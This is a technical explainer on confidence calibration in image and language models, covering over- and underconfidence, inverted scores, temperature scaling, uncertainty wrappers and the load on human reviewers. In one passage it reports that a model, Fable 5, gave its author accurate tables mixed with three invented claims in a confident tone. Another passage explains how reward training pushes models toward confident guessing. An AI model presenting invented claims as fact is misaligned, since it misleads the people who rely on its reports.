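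Inputs far from the training data can also produce very high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If you keep moving away from the origin in one direction, you eventually enter a region you never leave. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the others almost always grows in proportion to distance. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, a gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

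The theorem requires inputs without an upper limit, so it does not directly apply to camera images, whose pixel values have one. Hein and colleagues found, however, that image networks can also be highly confident on noise. The theorem is more relevant to a classifier that takes raw measurements. If a network trained on pressures in bars receives a value in pascals, the number is 100,000 times too large. A range check on the inputs would catch that error, but the confidence score might not.

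A third cause is a calibration set that is easier than the data in operation. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) adjusted the scores of several image models on clean photographs from ImageNet, a large set with 1,000 classes, then tested the models on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. For a recent model called EVA, the adjustment made calibration worse at the two highest levels, adding 0.034 to the ECE at the highest. The likely reason is that EVA was underconfident on clean photographs, so the adjustment raised its scores, and the raised scores were too high for the harder images.

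Language models have an additional cause. Developers first train them to predict text and then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they earn a high reward. Suppose that for a certain kind of question the answer is A 70% of the time and B 30%, with nothing in the question to tell the cases apart. As with the blurry cyclist image, text prediction has its lowest loss when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose the model instead earns one point for each correct answer. If it answers A with probability $q$, its average reward is

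$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is right only 70% of the time.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make this argument in general terms and extend it to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other. The loss for each pair is

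$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{r_w}{r_l}\right)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the factors by which the preferred and the other response have become more probable since this training began, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so it does not favour a probability that matches accuracy.

Xie and colleagues also experimented on Qwen3-4B, a small open model already trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on correct answers reduced its average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data made its confidence less reliable.

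A different reward can avoid much of the problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares rewards on several small language models. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score gave well-calibrated models. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating $p$ gives an average score of $0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$. This is lowest at $p = 0.7$, so overstating confidence reduces the average reward.

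Public tests also contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess can't lower the score and might raise it, so developers who train models for high scores end up encouraging confident guesses.

The chat format worsens calibration less than instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. Adding the chat format raised ECE by another 0.03.

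They then asked the tuned models how likely an answer was to be correct, presenting the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Engineers can therefore present a model's answer as the user's when they ask for a confidence score, which lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 in the experiment. Those averages cover all four options for each question, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the benefit for its actual answers could be different.

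### How overconfident current models are

It is no longer safe to assume that image models are overconfident. People came to expect overconfidence after Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that most of their networks had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. When Hekler and colleagues tested models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, three newer models were underconfident, while older ones were overconfident. On a second set of photographs collected in the same way, the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

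A factory that fits a recent model to its own photographs still can't assume that the confidence scores will be cautious. Hekler and colleagues also adapted the models to medical images. When they degraded images of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with the error rate, even in the newer models. They think the newer models are robust on ImageNet because they were first trained on huge numbers of similar photographs, and that this training doesn't help in the same way with specialised images.

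*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six commercial language models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, with three runs per question. The models received either only the documents that contained the answer or a full folder in which they had to find them. They gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table covers only answers with a confidence of 90 or more.

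| Model | Relevant documents only: average confidence / correct | Full folder: average confidence / correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 98.5 / 82.9% | 98.4 / 81.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.9 / 85.2% | 99.0 / 79.6% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 97.6 / 85.6% | 97.4 / 78.2% |
| Fable 5 | 94.5 / 94.8% | 93.5 / 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.8 / 92.9% | 93.1 / 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94.4 / 95.2% | 94.0 / 93.4% |

Three of the models were overconfident by 12 to 19 points, both with only the relevant documents and with the full folder. Fable 5 was calibrated with only the relevant documents but overconfident by almost 5 points with the full folder, so testing it on the relevant documents alone would not have revealed the deviation.

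The gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants changed the grade of 46 answers from wrong to right, about 3% of the total. That could account for the smaller gaps but is unlikely to explain all of the larger ones. Sánchez reports that confident wrong answers remained common under every scoring method.

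The models also tended to fail on the same questions. With the full folder, the average correlation between two models' results was 0.43, which fell to 0.21 after provisional regrading. A system that treats agreement between two models as independent evidence will therefore be overconfident.

Readers may not be able to detect errors from tone either. While preparing the paper, Sánchez received accurate tables and three invented claims about the study from Fable 5, all in the same confident tone. Sánchez found the invented claims by checking the source documents. This single case doesn't show how often such mixtures occur.

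A model's results on one task may not carry over to another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, although Gemini-3.1-Pro was among the most overconfident models on Sánchez's documents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation, had the worst score, 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%. A team should therefore test the exact model it will use on its own task.

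### Testing the band above the threshold

The most direct test for More is to take a random sample of accepted outputs, find the true answers and count the errors.

If the factory's reviewers use their 200 spare places to check accepted parts and find ten errors in a day, the observed rate is 5%, but a different sample would have given a different number. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible error rates:

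$$\frac{\hat e + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat e$ is the observed error rate, $n$ is the number of outputs checked, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the range is 2.7% to 9.0%. All of it is above the factory's limit of 1.3%, so one day is enough to establish the deviation. Telling 1.3% from 1% took about 50 days in the earlier example because the difference was so much smaller.

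The team should repeat the test for each important operating condition, but the samples for individual conditions are often too small. The night shift supplies 500 of the 9,000 accepted parts, so a random sample of 200 contains only about 11 night-shift parts. Even if all 11 are right, the interval extends to an error rate of 26%.

It is better to sample the night shift separately. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below the 3% limit, the reviewers would need 99 checks with no errors, since $0.97^{99} \approx 0.05$. But a night shift with a true error rate of 1% would pass that test only 37% of the time. A larger sample that allows a few errors is more practical.

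The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. Sánchez's three runs of each question were not independent, so the paper compares conditions by resampling whole questions instead of single answers. The same caution applies to several photographs of one part or consecutive frames of a video.

A small ECE does not replace this test. In the factory example, the gap is 0.04 for 90% of the outputs and zero for the rest, which gives an ECE of 0.036. That is lower than for most of the networks that Guo and colleagues measured before correction, yet the line accepts five times as many errors as intended. ECE counts a four-point gap the same anywhere on the scale. If accuracy at 0.70 fell to 66%, the reviewers would have 40 more errors to catch, whereas the same fall at 0.99 lets 360 more errors through.

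The confidence band used to test calibration should also match the threshold in use. When given only the relevant documents, Qwen3.8-Max was well calibrated on answers with a confidence of 90 or more. But it also gave 13 answers with a confidence between 80 and 89, and only five were right. A consumer with a threshold of 80 would have acted on all 13.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair divides every logit by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

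$$\hat q = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The doubled logits from the earlier example are 8 for pedestrian, 4 for cyclist and 2 for traffic sign. The answer is "pedestrian" at $T = 1$, $T = 2$ and $T = 4$, but the confidence falls as $T$ rises. At $T = 1$ it is 0.98. At $T = 2$ the logits become 4, 2 and 1, and the confidence is 0.84. At $T = 4$ it is 0.63.

Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled data held back from training. The network misclassifies some of these data, so the loss now penalises oversized logits. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Fitting the temperature takes a fraction of a second. The method relies on the held-back data resembling the data the network receives in operation.

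Temperature scaling divides both logits by the same number, so it can correct the factory's 0.99 only by making its 0.70 underconfident. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 4.60 gives 0.99, and a gap of 0.85 gives 0.70. A temperature of 1.56 reduces the larger gap to 2.94 and the confidence to 0.95, which matches the accuracy of the labels originally scored 0.99. But it also reduces 0.70 to 0.63, although 70% of the labels with that score are right.

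The scaling does not help the gate find the 450 errors either. In a two-class model it never changes the order of the scores, and all 9,000 parts still share one score. A threshold just below 0.95 accepts all of them, and a higher threshold sends them all to reviewers, who can handle only 1,200 parts a day. The factory can use the corrected score to estimate the size of the problem, but solving it requires a better classifier or more information about each part.

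With more than two classes, scaling can change the order of the scores. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration can make errors harder to detect. In a later paper, from 2024, they explain that calibration methods match average confidence to accuracy, which can also lower the scores of correct outputs. A team should therefore measure AUROC again after any correction.

A single temperature also leaves confidence too high for some groups. Suppose 150 of the 450 accepted errors are among the 500 night-shift parts, and the other 300 are among the 8,500 day-shift parts.

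| | Correct | Confidence after one temperature | Temperature the group needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 96.5% | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Night shift | 70% | 0.95 | 5.4 |

The accepted parts are calibrated as a whole, but the night shift's score is still 25 points too high. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes ordinary temperature scaling as a method for a single domain (one source or kind of data). The factory could fit a separate temperature for each shift if it had enough labelled parts from both. The night shift's 0.99 would then become 0.70, and the gate would send those parts to the reviewers.

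### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper extends this idea to many conditions. It leaves the classifier unchanged and estimates from outside how likely each output is to be wrong. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the method in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. The later paper by Groß and colleagues describes how it works for a classifier that reads traffic signs.

The engineers first list conditions that affect image quality, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree then groups inputs with similar error rates. It might split first on darkness and then, for dark images only, on whether the lens is dirty. The engineers count the errors in each group on separate calibration data. To be cautious, they use an upper limit for the error rate instead of the observed rate. If the model mislabels 40 of 400 calibration images in a group, the observed rate is 10%,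 but a one-sided 95% limit is about 13%. The wrapper would then report a confidence of 0.87.

A second component estimates whether the classifier is being used outside its intended scope. For a classifier of German traffic signs, for example, this component could check whether the car's GPS position is in Germany. The wrapper combines both estimates into one score. Domain experts can read the decision tree and check whether its splits make sense, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network.

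In the factory, a wrapper that split on the shift would make the score more accurate without improving the classifier. It would give the night-shift parts a score below 0.70 and send all 500 to the reviewers, who would then catch 450 of the 750 errors, raising coverage from 40% to 60%. But the reviewers would receive 1,500 parts a day, 300 more than they can handle. The line would still accept 300 wrong labels among 8,500 parts, an error rate of 3.5%, which is well above the limit.

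Wrappers and conformal prediction are the two common methods that offer a statistical guarantee for an existing model. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, such as "cyclist or pedestrian", that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two and found that the wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty for a single label, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. Most gates need a score for a single label, so a wrapper suits them better.

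The guarantee depends on calibration data that represent operating conditions, and such data are hard to obtain. Groß and colleagues started with 392 series of photographs, each showing a car's approach to a sign. They made 28 versions of each series, with simulated rain, haze, dirt and other defects based on real weather records and street locations. These versions cover many conditions, but they show no more than 392 signs, so an upper limit that treated every image as independent would be too optimistic.

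Finer groups make the problem worse because each has fewer calibration examples and so a more cautious limit. Even in a group with 20 examples and no errors, the one-sided 95% limit on the error rate is about 14%, so the wrapper could not report a confidence above 0.86.

A wrapper can also account only for recorded conditions. If a new supplier's parts have a surface finish that makes the classifier less accurate, and no input identifies the supplier, the tree will put them in the same groups as other suppliers' parts. The confidence scores for these parts will stay too high until somebody checks a sample of accepted parts and finds what the misclassified ones have in common.

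## Less: confidence lower than accuracy

Some car parks read number plates with a camera and print a paper ticket only when the recognition model's confidence is low. Kulaga's *Wie sicher ist sich die künstliche Intelligenz?* uses this as an example of underconfidence, where many drivers get a ticket although the model read their plates correctly. This annoys them but does no further harm, because the machine can print a ticket for every car. Underconfidence becomes hazardous when the fallback has limited capacity or carries its own risks.

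Suppose a new lamp changes the look of the factory's photographs, and 2,000 of the 9,000 parts a day that used to score 0.99 now score 0.90. The classifier still labels 99% of those 2,000 correctly, but their scores are below the 0.95 threshold, so the reviewers now receive 3,000 parts a day. They can check only 1,200, and the outcome depends on what the factory does with the other 1,800.

| | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Parts left waiting each day |
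|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 300 | 90 | 0 |
| Overflow chosen at random and waved through | 128 | 262 | 0 |
| Overflow chosen at random and held | 128 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Lowest scores reviewed first, the rest waved through | 302 | 88 | 0 |

The 3,000 deferred parts contain 320 errors, 300 among those scored 0.70 and 20 among those scored 0.90. Reviewers who see a random 40% of these parts catch 128 errors and miss 192. The line also accepts 70 errors above the threshold, for a total of 262 accepted errors. That is nearly three times as many as before, although the classifier makes no more mistakes.

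The usual metrics would not reveal the problem. AUROC stays at 0.85, the ECE is only 0.018, and the share of errors that score below the threshold rises from 77% to 82%, which makes the gate look safer. But the share of errors that reviewers catch falls to 33%.

Holding the overflow keeps the errors out, but after five days 9,000 parts are waiting, nearly a full day's production, and somebody will be under pressure to release them. Reviewing the lowest scores first works much better, because the scores still rank the parts well. This requires a queue that the factory can sort, and a line that needs each answer within seconds doesn't have one.

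Operators may also lower the threshold to 0.89, which brings accepted errors back to 90. This is a reasonable emergency measure, but it needs an expiry date because the lower threshold may stay in place long after everyone has forgotten the lamp. If the model then scores a new supplier's parts at 0.90 and is right about only 90% of them, the line accepts 50 errors in every 500 of those parts.

### Outvoted sensors and needless stops

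In the earlier fusion example, a camera that reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 outweighed a radar that reported none. If the camera is right 90% of the time but reports a confidence of only 0.7, the combined probability of a pedestrian falls from 0.69 to 0.37, and the system treats the road as clear. A low score is therefore cautious only when the camera reports no pedestrian.

A fallback can also do harm when it starts unnecessarily. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues study classifiers that withhold doubtful outputs, and they count needless omissions of correct outputs separately from useful omissions of wrong ones. By that count, 30% of the factory's deferrals were useful before the lamp changed and 11% afterwards. Zoppi and colleagues note that an omission by a pedestrian detector is likely to trigger emergency braking. A car that brakes hard on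 a clear road risks being hit from behind. They also note that stopping is not an option in aerospace, so the system has to tolerate the missing output some other way.

Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, trained a simulated driver to cover 150 metres quickly without hitting anything. When they sometimes deleted other vehicles from its view, it learned to drive defensively. When they also gave it a signal indicating which vehicles were missing, it generally finished faster while still accounting for the risk. The signal was perfect, unlike any real confidence score, but the experiment suggests that a score that is low everywhere is of little use because the driver has to be careful all the time.

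### A city-wide overload

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. A car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog.

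Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the state regulator that the spike began at about 5 pm. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

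Waymo's *Advice not control* reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. That may be enough when cars request help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them request it at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to notify cars that a region has lost power, so that they send fewer requests.

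The Waymo case shows that a fallback can work during small outages and fail in a large one, because deferrals with a common cause arrive at the same time. It doesn't establish that the cars were underconfident, since Waymo did not publish confidence scores and a car that drove on after a confirmation may have needed the confirmation.

### Alarms that people stop answering

The best evidence on how too many warnings affect people comes from hospitals. Hospital alerts usually flag a risk to the patient rather than a low confidence score from a model, so this evidence applies to deferral only by analogy.

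Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. At each site, they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at that threshold developed sepsis. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 individual alerts to find one patient who developed it within four hours.

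The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. False alarms were a heavy burden mainly because sepsis is rare (about 3% of encounters), so they outnumber true alarms even when only a small share of patients without sepsis trigger one. The threshold that caught 60% of cases also ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts.

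The number of alerts can also rise just when staff are busiest. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts from an earlier version of the model rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after its nurses complained. The remaining patients were sicker, and nobody checked the accuracy of the alerts, so many of the extra ones may have been justified, but nurses still had to find time for them.

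When people respond less to alerts, the remedy depends on whether they are overloaded or have become used to the alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept a reminder. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over time.

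These associations between clinicians' averages don't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, but they suggest that cutting uninformative and repeated alerts may help more than cutting the general workload. In the factory, only one in a hundred of the 2,000 extra parts has a wrong label. Reviewers who learn this may start to approve deferred parts at a glance, including those scored 0.70, of which three in ten are wrong. They would then catch fewer errors than the worked example assumes.

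### Why confidence falls below accuracy

Label smoothing can directly cause underconfidence. With two classes, mixing 80% of the original label with 20% of an even split between the classes gives the correct class a training target of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90. The loss on an easy part is then lowest at a confidence of 0.90, even if the classifier almost never gets such parts wrong. A factory that trained its classifier this way and kept its threshold at 0.95 would send most of its easiest parts to the reviewers.

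Mixup has a similar effect. It blends two training images and their labels, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that moderate mixing improved calibration but strong mixing made the models underconfident. One explanation is that a blended image sometimes resembles a real one, so the network learns a mixed label for an image that clearly belongs to one class.

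Averaging an ensemble's predictions lowers confidence. The highest class probability in the averaged prediction can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, so an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. It is usually more accurate, however, because the members make different mistakes. Suppose each member is 90% confident and 90% accurate, and the ensemble is right 93% of the time. Its average confidence is still at most 90%, so it is underconfident by at least three percentage points. If the members are overconfident, the same averaging improves calibration.

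Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that the effects of ensembling and data augmentation add up. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding Mixup to three kinds of ensemble raised accuracy but worsened calibration each time. To fix this, they applied Mixup only to classes on which the model was overconfident, which included cats and dogs far more often than cars and ships. For one type of ensemble, this cut the ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary Mixup and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2%.

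A temperature fitted on unusually hard data also makes scores too low. Suppose the factory's engineers calibrate on difficult parts, and the classifier is right on only 90% of those it scores at 0.99. A temperature of about 2.1 corrects the score to 0.90. The classifier is still right on 99% of ordinary parts, but all 9,000 now score 0.90 and go to the reviewers.

The cautious limit in an uncertainty wrapper also lowers confidence when calibration data are scarce. With $n$ examples and no errors, confidence can be at most $0.05^{1/n}$, which exceeds the factory's threshold of 0.95 only when $n$ is at least 59. The gate would therefore defer every part from a condition with fewer examples, however well the classifier handles it.

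Developers can also train a language model to hedge. Suppose they use a Brier-style penalty but count wrong answers three times as heavily. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, stating $p$ then costs on average

$$0.9(1-p)^2 + 3 \times 0.1\,p^2$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.75$. The model learns to report 0.75 for answers that are right nine times out of ten.

### How underconfident current models are

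Hekler and colleagues provide the clearest measurements for image models. ConvNeXt, one of the three newer models they found underconfident on ordinary photographs, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. ViT, an older model, was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. The newer models differ from the older ones in design, training data and regularisation, and Hekler and colleagues did not test which of these causes the underconfidence.

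Language models can be overconfident and underconfident on the same kind of task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also estimated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age at death. US life tables supply the true probability. The models were overconfident about being within one year, reporting 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%, but underconfident about being within 20 years, reporting 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

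Confidence changed less than accuracy as the task became easier or harder, a pattern that psychologists also find in people. Companies tend to automate tasks that a model does well, so underconfidence may be more common in deployed systems than the overall average suggests. A team that tested only hard cases would see overconfidence, lower all the scores, and worsen the underconfidence on easy cases.

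Michael and colleagues also found that the chat models without special training in reasoning gave a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers. With a threshold of 93%, a small drop in confidence could move many answers from 95% to 90% at once, and so into the review queue.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four of their question categories, although it tied for the best Brier score. Its ECE was 0.069, so its average underconfidence can't have exceeded about seven points. On questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the stronger models tended to state 25% but were right far more often. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told them that 25 means a random guess among four options.

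### Testing for underconfidence

The first check is whether reviewers can handle the number of deferrals. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for monitoring intensive-care patients, recommends agreeing on an alert budget with the staff before training the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If staff will accept two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of scores may trigger one. The factory's budget is 1,200 deferrals in 10,000 decisions, or 12%, but the faulty score defers 30%. A budget limits the workload but doesn't make the accepted outputs safe, so the threshold must also meet the limit on errors. If no threshold meets both limits, the factory needs a better classifier or more reviewers.

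A high deferral rate could also mean that the parts have become harder to classify. To find out, the team should measure accuracy just below the threshold. This is easier than testing accepted parts, because reviewers already look at the deferred ones. If they check a random 800 of the 2,000 parts scored 0.90 and find eight errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is 0.5% to 2.0%. The score implies an error rate of 10%, so one day's work is enough to show the deviation. The reviewers should not see the classifier's label first, since they might agree with it.

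Daily totals can hide an overload that lasts an hour. If the reviewers work 16 hours a day, their daily capacity of 1,200 parts is 75 an hour. If a batch of dirty parts sends them 125 in one hour, 50 are left over and the last of these waits another 40 minutes, even when the day's total is well under 1,200. The team can replay stored scores to find such peaks before deployment. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* did this for a children's intensive-care unit, varying the alert threshold, the time between predictions and the period of silence after each alert. Stored scores may not contain a rare event that affects many parts at once, such as a power cut, so the team should also simulate one.

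### When deliberate caution is justified

Hekler et al. and ffrench-Constant et al. both suggest that underconfidence is often preferable to overconfidence, but neither tested a system whose reviewers could run out of time. With enough reviewers, the factory could catch 20 more errors a day by checking the 2,000 extra parts, or 100 reviews per error caught. The extra checks are worthwhile for the brake component, where a wrong label costs as much as 200 reviews, but not for the part where it costs as much as 50. Even for the brake component, the factory would first need the capacity for 1,800 more reviews a day.

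It is usually better to keep the score calibrated and raise the threshold. Each consumer can then choose how cautious to be, and a fusion system can still give the sensor its proper weight. When calibration data are scarce, a lower bound is less misleading than a precise-looking estimate, and a supplier can provide both. Engineers who receive only the lower bound need to know that it already includes a safety margin, or they may add another.

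The people who choose the margin often don't bear its consequences. *Autonomously navigating the real world* says Waymo introduced its confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment. The Voice of San Francisco reports that during the blackout the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The head of the emergency department said city responders had to move many of the stalled cars, while Waymo mentioned only two such cases that it knew of in its filing.

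Underconfidence can also affect some users more than others. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that a Llama 3 model gave low confidence to a larger share of its correct answers in most other languages than it did in English. If one threshold applied to all languages, speakers of those languages would more often wait for a person to approve a correct answer. A team that accepts deliberate underconfidence should therefore record who will do the extra work and who will wait, and consult them before setting the margin.

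## Reverse: higher confidence on the wrong outputs

The factory's average confidence can match its accuracy while the gate sends the wrong parts to the reviewers. This would happen if the classifier still made 390 errors a day, but 381 of them were among the 9,000 parts scored 0.99 and only 9 among the 1,000 scored 0.70.

| | As intended | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels the line acts on | 90 | 381 |
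| Wrong labels the reviewers catch | 300 | 9 |
| Diagnostic coverage | 77% | 2.3% |
| Error rate among accepted parts | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Error rate among deferred parts | 30% | 0.9% |
| Average confidence | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.058 |
| Failure-detection AUROC | 0.85 | 0.46 |

A confidence score is inverted if its failure-detection AUROC is below 0.5, either overall or within a subgroup. In the factory, gating on an inverted score raises the error rate among the labels the line acts on from 3.9% to 4.2%. Reviewers who picked 1,000 parts at random would catch about 39 errors, four times as many as they catch now.

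A reversed score causes similar problems in its other uses. A person who checks the lowest-scoring outputs first starts with those least likely to be wrong. Sensor fusion gives a camera the most weight when the camera is most likely to be wrong, and a fallback tends to start on easy inputs rather than hard ones.

### What the usual checks would show

A dashboard that tracks accuracy, average confidence and the number of deferrals would show no change, and neither would a histogram of the scores. Comparing average confidence with accuracy doesn't help either, because the score is 3.2 points too high on 9,000 parts and 29.1 points too low on 1,000, and these errors cancel exactly in the average.

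The ECE rises from zero to 0.058. This is within the range Guo and colleagues found for most of their networks, so an engineer might take the rise for ordinary miscalibration and try to rescale the scores.

An AUROC of 0.46 also understates the problem. The factory has only two scores, so 88% of the pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half, which pulls the AUROC close to a harmless 0.5. Where the two scores differ, the wrong output has the higher one 83% of the time. A team should therefore look at diagnostic coverage as well, which at 2.3% clearly shows the problem.

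The reviewers would notice that they find 9 errors a day instead of 300. They might conclude that the classifier is underconfident, as it was under the new lamp, and ask for a lower threshold. To tell the two deviations apart, they need to check some accepted parts too. If they fill their 200 spare places with accepted parts and find 8 errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is 2.0% to 7.7%. The interval for 9 errors in 1,000 deferred parts is 0.5% to 1.7%. The accepted parts clearly have a higher error rate, which underconfidence alone would not explain.

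### Uninformative scores and sign errors

If the score is uninformative, deferring the outputs with the lowest scores is like deferring at random. This wastes the reviewers' time, but it doesn't make wrong outputs less likely than correct ones to be reviewed.

Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, found both problems among 20 language models. Each model answered 524 questions. After each answer, it chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it, and these two choices gave a confidence score from 0 to 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52. It kept nearly all its answers, and those it kept were right as often as those it withdrew. DeepSeek-R1's score was usually higher on wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.03. It kept 18% of its answers, and only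 a quarter of those were right, while 99% of the answers it withdrew were right. Using only the most confident tenth of DeepSeek-R1's answers would have cut accuracy from 85.3% to 11.3%.

DeepSeek-R1's choices were highly informative, but in the reverse direction. Reversing the scale would give an AUROC of 0.97, while the best of the other 19 models reached 0.72. This pattern looks more like a misread instruction than poor judgement, though Cacioli did not test that explanation. The inversion may also be limited to one kind of task, since the paper gives DeepSeek-R1's AUROC on only two of the six kinds, and it was 0.50 on one and zero on the other.

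A sign error in software can look the same. Some methods produce an uncertainty score, which is high when the model is unsure, and a programmer may mistakenly use it as a confidence score. In the factory, this would turn an AUROC of 0.85 into 0.15. To avoid this mistake, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, made higher values mean "error" for every signal before computing AUROC. The below-chance result they found for entropy in a reasoning model was therefore not a sign error. A team can also check the sign by comparing the confidence the system gives to a few very clear inputs and a few very poor ones. If the sign is wrong, correcting one line of code fixes the score completely.

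### Why a stricter threshold can make things worse

Raising the threshold makes the system reject the lowest-scoring outputs it used to accept. The error rate among the outputs it still accepts falls only if the rejected ones were wrong more often. In the inverted factory, a threshold of 0.95 rejects a group with a 0.9% error rate and keeps one with a 4.2% error rate.

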